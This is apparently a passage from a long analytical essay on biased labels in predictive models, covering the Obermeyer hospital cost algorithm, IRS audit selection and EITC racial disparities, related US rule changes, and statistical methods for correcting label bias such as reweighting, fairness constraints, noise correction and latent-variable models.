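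A medical label can have the same flaw even when it doesn't measure spending. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These are signs of frequent contact with doctors, not causes of stroke. The paper attributes the problem to the model's design, but the label probably contributes too. A stroke appears in a patient's record only if the patient reaches a doctor who diagnoses it, so a model trained on recorded strokes partly predicts who seeks care.

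The count of chronic conditions is open to this objection too, because a diabetic who never sees a doctor has no diagnosis. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94, despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went unrecorded as a result, the difference of 26.3 per cent understates the bias. The illness label is closer to need than cost is, but it still has a gap, and its size is unknown. (Some researchers treat need as a hidden variable and estimate it from several indicators at once.)

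Keeping the label and requiring the model to meet a fairness criterion can increase discrimination. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* finds that enforcing equalized odds can have this effect when the data contain measurement error. Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, argue more broadly that popular fairness constraints often harm the groups they are meant to protect. For the cost algorithm, a criterion computed against cost would have had little to correct.

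### Illness or benefit

Illness is arguably also the wrong target, because a hospital with few places should offer them to the patients whom the programme would help most, and these may not be the sickest. A patient with advanced cancer may gain little from extra appointments, while a patient with badly controlled diabetes might avoid an amputation.

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that benefit is the real aim. They explain that hospitals assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and that this assumption turns a difficult question about cause and effect into a simpler one about prediction. Their own comparison relies on it as well. The benefit to a patient with features x is

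B(x) = E[health with the programme | x] − E[health without it | x]

No record contains the programme's effect on a patient, since each patient either joins or does not. Suppose the programme would reduce one patient's hospital stays from 3.0 to 2.9 a year and another's from 2.0 to 1.0. A model trained to predict illness or cost would rank the first patient higher, but the programme would help the second ten times as much.

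Estimating B(x) requires data on similar patients who did and did not join. The best source would be a trial that offered places at random to eligible patients, followed them for at least a year and recorded outcomes other than cost. A cheaper alternative is to compare patients just above and just below the automatic cut-off at the 97th percentile, since they are nearly alike. But this would show the benefit only for patients near the cut-off, and only if crossing it made people much more likely to enrol.

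Either study would need many patients. Suppose 30 per cent of patients would go into hospital without the programme and 25 per cent with it. A trial would need about 2,500 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Testing whether the effect was five percentage points larger for Black patients than for White patients would take about 10,000 people, half of them Black and half White. People in the programme accounted for only about 1,300 patient-years in the hospital's data, or 1.3 per cent of the total, so several hospitals would have to combine their data.

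The objection is right about the aim, but it does not justify using cost as the label. Even without knowing B(x) exactly, we can doubt that past trouble getting care makes patients benefit less. These patients might well benefit more, if the programme's nurses and appointments provide care they had been missing.

Insurers that run these programmes to save money should predict avoidable costs, not total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that saving money is part of the purpose, but they report that the programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deterioration that puts people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The model trained on avoidable costs selected 50% more Black patients than the one trained on total cost.

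### Whether developers moved away from cost

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's maker after they finished their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients.

The researchers and the company then kept the features and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because nothing else had changed. It is weaker evidence that the new scores identify need, because the new label includes health, which the test also measures, a weakness similar to that in the test of the admissions rubric.

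The two sides planned to continue working together, without payment, and to include a better health measure in a future version of the product. The 2019 paper describes this as a goal, so it does not establish that hospitals ever received the new version. Obermeyer and colleagues also hoped that other companies would follow, but there appears to be no public count of the developers or insurers that have stopped using cost as a label. The bias checklist, published in 2022, still described cost as a label that algorithms often predict. This is only weak evidence about practice, because the description illustrated the earlier finding and was not based on an industry survey.

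Researchers have begun to ask whether labels are suitable. The first item on one checklist is whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Its developers tried the checklist on models that predict hospital readmission within 30 days.

*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a hospital model that its developers abandoned before anyone used it because they noticed a similar problem. The hospital wanted to free beds by sending case managers to patients who could leave soon, so the model predicted how long each patient would stay. It learned that patients from poorer postcodes tended to stay longer, so the hospital would have sent case managers mainly to patients from richer ones. Length of stay, like cost, was recorded accurately, but it also reflected the patients' circumstances.

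### US rules on patient-care algorithms

In April 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. The rule's ban on discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" took effect on 1 May 2025, according to law firm McDermott Will & Emery's briefing *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. The term covers algorithms, formulas, calculators and flowcharts, according to law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

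The regulation also requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. This wording is from the version in force in February 2026, which appears in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, not their labels. A hospital would have had to identify the cost algorithm because it used age and sex, but reviewing its inputs would not have suggested racial bias. The general ban applies whatever the inputs are.

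A second change, in July 2026, weakened protection against unintended bias. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, and HHS's regulations had applied this to discriminatory effects as well as intent. A final rule (HHS, 2026) ended liability for disparate impact under those regulations. It took effect immediately, without the usual public consultation, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. An algorithm that excludes race and predicts cost accurately for everyone can have a discriminatory effect without evidence of intent, so the Title VI regulations would now be of little use against it. The rule did not amend the separate Section 1557 regulation, but it is uncertain whether HHS will still treat unintended effects as discrimination under that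 regulation.

Hospitals may also receive less information about the tools they buy. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, reports that HHS has finalised a rule, HTI-5, which removes the requirement for certified health software to include "model cards", standard documents that describe a predictive AI model and its risks. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, has promised to keep providing such documentation, but smaller developers are not required to.

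## Tax audits: any misreporting or the amount misreported

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can measure what it wants to predict more directly than a hospital can measure need. Its National Research Program picks tax returns at random, and examiners check them almost line by line. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used about 71,900 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 to test ways of choosing whom to audit. Random selection avoids selective labels, since the data are not limited to people the IRS already suspected. Each record gives the unpaid tax in dollars, so the construct gap depends mainly on how the designer uses that number.

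One option is to turn it into a yes-or-no label that records whether the return understates the tax owed by more than $200. The other is to predict the dollars. If p is the chance that a return is wrong and m is the average unpaid tax when it is, then

expected unpaid tax = p × m

A model trained on the yes-or-no label learns only p, while a model trained on dollars learns the product of p and m. The product is closer to the goal Black and colleagues assume, recovering as much unpaid tax as possible within a limited budget.

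### A probable small error and a possible large one

Suppose the IRS must choose between two returns. The figures are hypothetical.

| | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong | 95% | 40% |
| Unpaid tax if it is wrong | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected unpaid tax | $950 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $25 | $400 |
| Expected unpaid tax per dollar spent | $38 | $20 |

The yes-or-no label ranks A first, and the dollar label ranks B first. If the IRS can do only one audit, choosing A gives up $7,050 on average, but choosing B means auditing an honest taxpayer six times out of ten.

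Black and colleagues suggest that returns like A come from people with lower incomes because errors on those people's returns are easier to predict. In the random audits, the share of returns with errors rises with income, and the average error is largest in the top tenth. But the IRS audits fewer than one return in a hundred, so it selects only those with the very highest scores. If 60 per cent of high-income returns are wrong but the model cannot tell which, they all score about 0.60. If only 30 per cent of low-income returns are wrong but the model can identify some of them with 95 per cent certainty, all the audits go to those returns.

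### More revenue, more fruitless audits

Black and colleagues trained each model on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest. They then scaled the results up to the whole country, assuming that the IRS audits the top 0.644 per cent of returns, its average rate in those years. Linear discriminant analysis is a simple method similar to the one the IRS has historically used. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees and can learn more complicated patterns.

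| Label and model | Unpaid tax found per year | Cost of audits | Audits finding no significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $200: linear discriminant analysis | $6.07 billion | $0.21 billion | 12.8% |
| Over $200: random forest | $3.05 billion | $0.08 billion | 3.5% |
| Over $200: gradient boosting | $4.05 billion | $0.08 billion | 4.2% |
| Dollars: random forest | $10.22 billion | $0.50 billion | 23.3% |
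| Dollars: gradient boosting | $10.20 billion | $0.50 billion | 20.0% |
| Perfect knowledge of the dollars | $29.40 billion | $0.33 billion | 0% |

Changing the random forest's label from whether a taxpayer misreported to the dollar amount misreported more than tripled the unpaid tax it found. The audits cost six times as much, but each extra dollar spent brought in about $17. With the yes-or-no label, the random forest selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. With the dollar label, audit rates rose with income across almost the whole income range, much as they would if the IRS knew every amount in advance. However, only 23 per cent of the individuals selected with the dollar label would also have been selected with that knowledge.

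The simple model is an exception. It was also trained on the yes-or-no label, but it selected mainly higher-income taxpayers for audit and found twice as much unpaid tax as the random forest. The random forest predicted the label more accurately but did worse at the actual task, as did the "kitchen sink" model in the admissions experiment.

Raising the threshold from $200 to $1,000 changed little, and raising it to $5,000 concentrated audits even more on lower incomes. At $10,000, the random forest selected almost only high-income taxpayers, and the audits found $10.1 billion, about as much as with the dollar label. About 64 per cent of these audits counted as finding nothing, but the paper's definition of nothing includes any error below $10,000. As with the income threshold in Adult, the results depend on which threshold the designer chooses, a choice the dollar label doesn't require.

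Keeping the yes-or-no label and adding a fairness criterion worked badly. When Black and colleagues required equal true positive rates across income groups, the random forest's revenue fell to $0.69 billion, and it still selected too few people with the highest incomes. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced revenue by only about $50 million, but revenue was still less than a third of what the model trained on the dollar label raised.

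The dollar label also differs from the true amount misreported, because even random audits miss some of the evasion by people with the highest incomes. The researchers also capped extreme amounts before training. Both probably lead the model to underestimate how much the richest taxpayers misreport.

### What a fixed budget changes

All these results hold the number of audits constant. If the IRS has a fixed budget instead, the relevant comparison is in the last row of the two-return example. For $400, it can audit one return like B and expect $8,000, or sixteen like A and expect $15,200.

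Black and colleagues estimate that an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. They set a budget of $125 million for each model's audits, roughly what they estimate the IRS spent on examiners' time. When audits followed each random forest's ranking until the money ran out, they found $3.7 billion using the model trained to predict whether there was any misreporting and $2.2 billion using the model trained to predict the amount. When returns were ranked by expected gain per dollar spent, nearly all audits went to people with lower incomes, whichever label the model was trained on.

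That last method appeared to find as much as $21.1 billion, but this is probably too high because the figures for unpaid tax come from thorough research audits, while the costs come from ordinary ones. Many ordinary audits are just a letter about a single item, which would not uncover everything that a line-by-line check does. Even so, using the dollar label raises more money only if the agency can afford the resulting audits.

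### Which dollars count

The yes-or-no label does not fully explain whom the IRS audits. Its models are confidential, but the simple kind it has historically used tends to select people with higher incomes. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited people with the lowest incomes at a higher rate than anyone except those earning nearly $1 million. This high rate at the lowest incomes almost disappears when Black and colleagues leave out people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) and had little business income. The EITC supports low- and middle-income workers. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143, depending mainly on earnings and the number of children. It is refundable, so the government pays out any amount that exceeds the tax a person owes.

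Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied the same system by race, using about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood:

P(Black | name, place) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black)

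The formula assumes that names and places are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. The researchers therefore calculated the disparity in two ways. The first counts a person with a 0.8 probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one, which blurs the groups and tends to understate the disparity. The second fits a straight line through the audit rates at each probability and compares its values at 0 and 1, which tends to overstate the disparity. Voter records from North Carolina, where about 2.5 million matched taxpayers had stated their race, supported treating the two results as lower and upper limits.

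The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The lower figure is based on audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others. Black taxpayers claim the earned income tax credit (EITC) more often, but in the researchers' main calculation this explained only about a fifth of the difference. About 70 per cent arose because Black EITC claimants were audited more often than other claimants. Black claimants were also audited more often than other claimants with similar amounts of unpaid tax.

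Most EITC audits come from the Dependent Database program, which looks for overclaimed refundable credits rather than all unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues tested whether this target mattered by simulating different targets on the random audits of EITC claimants, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45 per cent.

| How the IRS chooses returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unpaid tax per audit |
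|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Predicting overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the actual disparity, while predicting total unpaid tax reversed it. Suppose one claimant wrongly receives $4,000 in credits for an ineligible child. Another hides business income, wrongly receiving $3,000 in credits and avoiding $15,000 in tax. Ranking by overclaimed credits puts the first claimant higher, although the second owes more than four times as much.

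Elzayn and colleagues estimate that 26.6 per cent of Black claimants made an error about a dependent, compared with 16.3 per cent of other claimants, while the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. One likely reason for the errors is that the rules often stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

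Both targets in the simulation are dollar amounts, so a dollar label can also be biased if it counts only some of the misreported dollars. The researchers also found evidence that the disparity does not come from predicting the amount of overclaimed credits rather than the probability of an overclaim.

Changing the target would not remove prediction errors. The model that predicts total unpaid tax selects Black claimants for audit at about a quarter of the rate for others, whereas the true amounts would justify just under half. Errors in the credit model instead raise the audit rate for Black claimants. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check claims, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's name.

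### The case for auditing credits

The IRS has practical reasons to concentrate on credits. Elzayn and colleagues put the cost of auditing an EITC return at $23.09, or $369.70 if it includes substantial business income. They estimate that aiming audits at total unpaid tax would raise the cost of EITC audits almost tenfold, though the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the average EITC audit takes five hours and that the share of EITC payments made in error rose from 24 per cent in 2020 to 32 per cent in 2022. The IRS also faces political pressure. The high audit rate dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in return for stricter enforcement, but Congress does not require the IRS to prioritise credits over other unpaid tax.

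Another attraction of these audits is that most appear to find misreporting, but their success rate partly measures who answers letters. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, points out that the IRS records a "change" when a taxpayer does not reply or sends too little proof. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal EITC audits in which up to 75 per cent ended in a finding against the taxpayer because of missing or insufficient replies or undeliverable mail. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. The IRS also uses past results to plan new audits. An audit can seriously harm an honest claimant, since the IRS usually holds back the refund until a pre-payment audit ends.

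### Changes since 2023

In May 2023 Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings indicated that it might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately. The agency was considering shifting its focus from EITC overclaims to "broader tax issues". That September the IRS (2023) announced that it would substantially reduce postal audits of refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was testing two other ways to select EITC cases.

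The IRS cut EITC audits in fiscal year 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. But the agency still had to define how it would reduce the racial disparity. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. FedScoop reported that GAO had found no evidence of a comprehensive review of the Dependent Database's rules, and that some of the database's risk scores dated from 2001.

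Staff cuts then reduced audits of all kinds. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that audit revenue dropped from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion and that the IRS started 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27 per cent, according to Taxgirl (2026), so the cuts did little to change the balance of audits between rich and poor. Hood (2026), in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reported that in September 2026 audits still fell mainly on those two groups. The pressure to police tax credits has also grown. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, puts the improper payment rate for refundable credits at 26.5 per cent in 2025, up from 21.9 per cent the year before.

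Newer software could change the target again. The Star-Telegram reports that the IRS paid the data company Palantir $1.8 million to test three AI models for choosing cases, though it is unclear whether the agency will use them. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* proposes that the agency's models use audit results. If those results come from ordinary audits and count a failure to respond as misreporting, a model could learn to pick people who do not answer letters.

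According to an IRS document, the agency's current selection methods aim to find the "highest value" cases, but the public accounts do not define value. If it means unpaid tax per audit, the work of Black and colleagues suggests that a model would favour high-income returns. The same model would probably direct audits back to people with low incomes if value means unpaid tax per dollar spent on audits.

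## Correcting a biased label: what each method must assume

In the earlier example, groups A and B had 1,000 people each, and past assessors labelled 400 people in A and 300 in B as qualified. We assumed that 400 people in each group were actually qualified and that the assessors had overlooked 100 of those in B. But the labels would be the same if only 300 people in B were qualified and the assessors had made no mistakes.

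Let q be the share of B that is truly qualified and m the share of those people whom the labels miss. If the labels never pass an unqualified person, the data tell a developer only that

q(1 − m) = 0.30

| Truly qualified in B (q) | Qualified people the labels miss (m) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 35% | 14% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |

The labels are the same in every row, so a method that uses only the labels must give the same answer for each. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and a larger sample does not solve it. Chance could move the recorded 30 per cent by about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 people, and by only 0.1 with a million, but the developer would still not know which row produced it.

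More detail about each person does not solve the problem either. Suppose 600 people in each group have strong applications and 400 have weak ones.

| Labelled as qualified | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applications | 336 of 600 (56%) | 252 of 600 (42%) |
| Weak applications | 64 of 400 (16%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |

Both rates in B are three quarters of those in A. The assessors may have overlooked a random quarter of B's qualified people, or people in B may really be less likely to be qualified than people in A with similar applications.

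If the assessors were at fault, extra data can do harm. Suppose a model selects anyone with a better than even chance. If trained only on A, it would select the strong applicants in both groups, but once it is also trained on B's labels, it would reject everyone in B. Li and colleagues, whose paper supplied the narrower definition of the construct gap, found that collecting more data can make bias worse when developers overlook errors in the labels.

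### "What you see is what you get" and "we're all equal"

Developers therefore have to add an assumption. Friedler and colleagues describe two that most fairness research relies on, often without stating them. "What you see is what you get" means that the recorded data closely reflect the construct, so people who look similar in the data are similar in the construct. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the construct, so a large difference in the data must come from measurement. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions contradict each other when the recorded labels differ between groups.

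The first assumption is strongest where somebody has checked the label against the construct. For example, a tax agency that overrode the findings of the random audits because two groups "should" owe the same would audit the wrong people. Groups can also differ for reasons that a decision-maker needs to know about. In the hospital study, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients, so a hospital that assumed equal need would have given Black patients too few places.

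The assumption that "we're all equal" is more plausible when there is independent evidence of biased measurement and no good reason to expect the groups to differ in the construct. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, worked differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. A college that treated the whole score gap as a gap in ability would also be making an assumption, and it would be less plausible than assuming equality.

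The second assumption also has a moral version, which holds that the groups may differ now but should be treated as equal because the differences come from circumstances nobody chose, such as a bad local school. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, for whom much depends on when in a person's life society should equalize opportunity. Two colleges could reasonably make different assumptions about the same scores if one wants to reward achievement at 18 and the other wants to find potential at birth.

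The moral version is harder to refute with data. It may justify admitting students who have learned less mathematics because their schools taught less, but it does not make a prediction that they will pass an advanced course more accurate, and the college would probably need to offer them extra teaching.

Both assumptions are false when labels exaggerate a real difference between groups, as in the 35 per cent row of the first table. Friedler and colleagues show that, in this case, a college that trusts the data gives the lower-scoring group worse decisions than its members' ability warrants, while one that equalises the groups' results does this to the higher-scoring group.

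### Reweighting the training data

One way to apply the second assumption is to leave every label as it is but make some examples count for more in training. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, such as demographic parity. They also assume that whoever assigned the recorded labels tried to be accurate, so that these are as close to the true labels as the amount of bias allows. Closeness here has a technical definition (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and for demographic parity it implies that

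true odds = k × recorded odds

where the odds are the chance of a positive label divided by the chance of a negative one, and k is the same for everyone in a group.

Nobody knows k in advance, so the program searches for it. It trains a model, checks which groups the model selects too rarely, and gives more weight to those groups' positive examples and less to their negative ones. It repeats these steps until the model roughly meets the criterion.

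For the simple example, Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, give a formula for the weight. It is the odds of a positive label in A divided by the odds in B:

(0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.30/0.70) = 1.56

Giving each positive example from group B a weight of 1.56 raises the group's weighted share of positives from 30 to 40 per cent. The score of a strong applicant from B rises from 42 to 53 per cent, above the cut-off of 50, and a weak applicant's rises from 12 to 17 per cent. The model now selects the strong applicants from both groups.

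Whether this is an improvement depends on the true share, which is unknown. The table shows the number of mistakes the model makes in B, including both qualified people it rejects and unqualified people it selects.

| Truly qualified in B | 40% | 35% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants who are qualified | 336 of 600 | 294 of 600 | 252 of 600 |
| Mistakes without reweighting | 400 | 350 | 300 |
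| Mistakes with reweighting | 328 | 362 | 396 |

Reweighting removes 72 mistakes if the groups are equal, but adds 96 if the labels were right. It also does slight harm in the middle column, where the labels are biased against B but by less than the developer assumed. The correction can harm the people it was meant to help. For example, if the decision is whether to grant a loan and "qualified" means able to repay, the right-hand column has 348 people in B with debts they cannot repay.

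Reweighting also fails in the original version of the example. The model could predict the labels perfectly there, so the 100 overlooked people had features that never appeared with a positive label. Their recorded odds were therefore zero, and multiplying them by any k leaves them at zero. Reweighting can help only if some people like them were correctly labeled positive.

Jiang and Nachum tested their method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20 per cent of the training images to "2". A model trained on the altered labels classified 88.2 per cent of the test images correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.2 per cent, close to the 97.9 per cent of a model trained on the true labels. But the researchers had supplied the proportion of digits that should be twos, about 10 per cent. An employer does not know what proportion of applicants in each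 group is qualified.

On the Adult dataset, the same method cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, but the error rate rose from 14.2 to 16.5 per cent. The researchers could measure errors only against the recorded incomes. If those incomes are right, the predictions got worse, but if they are biased in the way the method assumes, the predictions may have improved.

### Fairness constraints that recover the true rule

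A developer can also keep the weights equal and require the model to satisfy a fairness criterion on the recorded labels. Blum and Stangl proved that this constraint can improve accuracy by stopping the model from learning the errors in its labels, although researchers usually expect it to reduce accuracy.

One way to correct for biased labels is to choose the most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on those labels. This model can also be the best on the true labels if group A's labels are correct and, in group B, a random share of the truly positive people are labeled negative, regardless of their other features. The method also assumes that the best possible rule selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both.

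Random omissions from the labels do not change the share of positive cases a rule finds. In the example, selecting strong applicants finds 336 of the 400 qualified people in A, or 84 per cent. If the labels randomly miss a quarter of the qualified people in B, the same rule finds 252 of the 300 still labelled qualified, which is also 84 per cent. The right rule still passes the test, but a model that rejects everyone in B now fails unless it also rejects everyone in A.

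That exception matters when B is large. With 1,000 people in each group, selecting the strong applicants produces 724 apparent mistakes and rejecting everybody produces only 700, so the constrained model would select nobody. If A has 2,000 people instead, selecting the strong applicants produces 1,052 apparent mistakes and rejecting everybody produces 1,100, so the model learns the right rule. Blum and Stangl give exact conditions of this kind. For example, if B is at most a third of the data and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the method works even if nearly all of B's positive labels are missing.

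Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, would rule out the correct choice of selecting the strong applicants. The false positive rate of that selection is 44 per cent in A but appears to be 50 per cent in B, because the label counts the overlooked people as unqualified.

These results assume unlimited data and depend heavily on the errors being random. If all 100 overlooked people in B had strong applications, the right rule would appear to find only 236 of B's 300 labelled positives, or 79 per cent, and would fail the test. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and model, but still requires the best rule to be fair. If B really has fewer qualified people and its labels are right, the constrained model will choose the same rule as before, because the data are the same, and make the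 96 extra mistakes.

Blum and Stangl accept that assuming equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They suggest the assumption is more plausible for crimes where arrest rates differ sharply between groups but offending rates appear similar. That is a good example because the evidence about offending comes from outside the arrest records.

They also give a case in which comparing base rates does not reveal the problem. Suppose that A's labels are right and mark 25 per cent as qualified, and that B has 600 unqualified and 200 qualified people. Two thirds of B's unqualified people never enter the data, and half of its qualified people are labelled unqualified. The data then contain 400 people from B, of whom 100 are labelled qualified, or 25 per cent, as in A. Reweighting would change nothing, although half of B's qualified people have the wrong label.

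### Correcting for each group's error rates

If developers know how often the labels are wrong, they do not need to assume that the groups are equal. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, use two error rates for each group: e⁺, the share of truly positive people with a negative label, and e⁻, the share of truly negative people with a positive one. One of their methods changes the penalty for each mistake in training, so that on average the model is penalised as if it had seen the true labels. For people with the same features, this amounts to

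true share = (recorded share − e⁻)/(1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

With e⁺ = 0.25 and e⁻ = 0, the recorded rate of 42 per cent for strong applicants in B becomes 0.42/0.75, or 56 per cent. This is the true rate if the labels miss a random quarter of the qualified people, whereas reweighting gave 53 per cent. If the labels are right, 56 per cent is 14 points too high.

Ignoring differences in label error rates can harm the group with accurate labels. Wang and colleagues showed this on the Adult dataset by flipping a random 30 per cent of women's labels, in both directions, and then requiring equal true positive rates for men and women. Accuracy fell from 91.6 to 88.3 per cent for women and from 80.4 to 73.0 per cent for men, whose labels had not been altered. This is compatible with Blum and Stangl's result, because their labels err in only one direction. When labels are flipped both ways, some positive labels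 are wrong, and a good rule that rejects the people who have them appears to miss positive cases.

In a larger test on the Adult dataset, the researchers flipped labels at different rates for men and women. Unfairness in the table is the gap between the sexes in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger, in percentage points.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
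| Original | 83.8% | 0.5 |
| Altered, no correction | 76.1% | 8.4 |
| Altered, corrected with the true error rates | 81.2% | 1.5 |
| Altered, corrected with estimated error rates | 76.0% | 1.4 |

The correction made the model much fairer in both cases, but it restored accuracy only when the researchers used error rates they had chosen themselves. On the German Credit data, which has just 1,000 records, correcting with the true rates raised unfairness from 2.7 points to 11.8. The formula suggests that chance variation was the cause. The researchers had flipped 55 per cent of men's positive labels and 35 per cent of their negative ones, so the correction divides by 0.10 (1 − 0.55 − 0.35), which magnifies chance variation tenfold.

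To estimate the error rates, Wang and colleagues train a first model on the recorded labels and look for people whose label disagrees with a confident prediction. This works well if the features almost determine the true label, but otherwise it counts ordinary uncertainty as label error. In the example, the procedure would treat every strong applicant as truly qualified. It would estimate that the labels miss 58 per cent of the qualified people in B, where the true figure is 25 per cent or zero, and 44 per cent in A, where the labels are right.

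When the researchers applied the method to the Adult dataset without adding any errors, accuracy fell from 83.8 to 77.0 per cent and unfairness rose from 0.5 to 3.5 points, measured against the recorded labels. They warn that correcting labels that were already accurate could create more inequality, and they discourage using the method just to make a model look fair.

### Several proxies for one construct

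Psychologists rarely rely on a single test question, and a hospital does not have to rely on a single measure of health. A latent-variable model treats the construct as a hidden quantity that influences several recorded proxies at once. For proxy j and a person in group g,

Yⱼ = aⱼ + λⱼY* + δⱼg + error

where Y* is the construct, aⱼ is a constant and λⱼ is how strongly the proxy responds to the construct. Let g be 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Then δⱼ is the amount by which the proxy is too high or too low for people in B who have the same Y* as people in A. It is a construct gap for one proxy.

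In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to data released with the hospital study. They first kept cost as the only label and adjusted the model for race. At equal scores, Black patients still had more chronic conditions than White patients, and the adjustment only slightly reduced the difference. They then estimated a hidden health variable from several proxies, including costs, chronic conditions and high blood pressure, and predicted that instead of cost. This largely removed the difference.

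The usual version of the model assumes that proxies are related only through the construct, so that among equally healthy patients, costs are unrelated to diagnoses. Medical records probably violate this assumption. Someone who seldom sees a doctor has both lower costs and fewer diagnoses, and the agreement between the two will raise the model's estimate of that person's health.

The identification problem also returns in a new form. If D is the average difference in the construct between B and A, the average difference in each proxy is

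λⱼD + δⱼ

Three proxies give three such differences, but there are four unknowns, D and one δ for each proxy. The analyst therefore has to assume that at least one proxy is unbiased, or make an equivalent assumption. Several proxies still help, because a biased one will stand out if the others are unbiased, as cost did beside the blood tests. If all of them understate B by the same amount, the model will underestimate B's level of the construct.

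Kraus and Kern, in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, compared two ways of making this choice. One uses the same measurement scale for everyone, which preserves average differences between groups. The other fits a separate scale to each group, which removes those differences, much like assuming "we're all equal". In simulations with 1,000 patients each, the common scale gave smaller errors and scores that meant the same thing for both groups. But they had built real group differences in cost and health into the simulated data, so a method that removed those differences was bound to do worse.

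Kraus and Kern's results on the hospital data give little basis for choosing between the two models of past health costs. The models fitted almost equally well, at 0.83 and 0.82 on an index where 1 is perfect. Switching between them when predicting health changed the average squared error for Black patients only from 1.005 to 1.008. Kraus and Kern conclude that analysts should not choose by fit alone. Even with the common scale, Black patients had higher blood sugar and blood pressure than White patients with the same score, while White patients had more anaemia.

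### Prior beliefs and a few true outcomes

A Bayesian measurement model makes the assumption explicit by assigning each possibility a prior probability. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the labels miss a quarter of B's qualified people and that they miss nobody. Both possibilities predict the recorded 30 per cent equally well, so the developer should still consider them equally likely after seeing the labels. A colleague who began with odds of 90 to 10 should likewise keep those odds. The first developer's estimate for a strong applicant from B is 49 per cent, halfway between 42 and 56.

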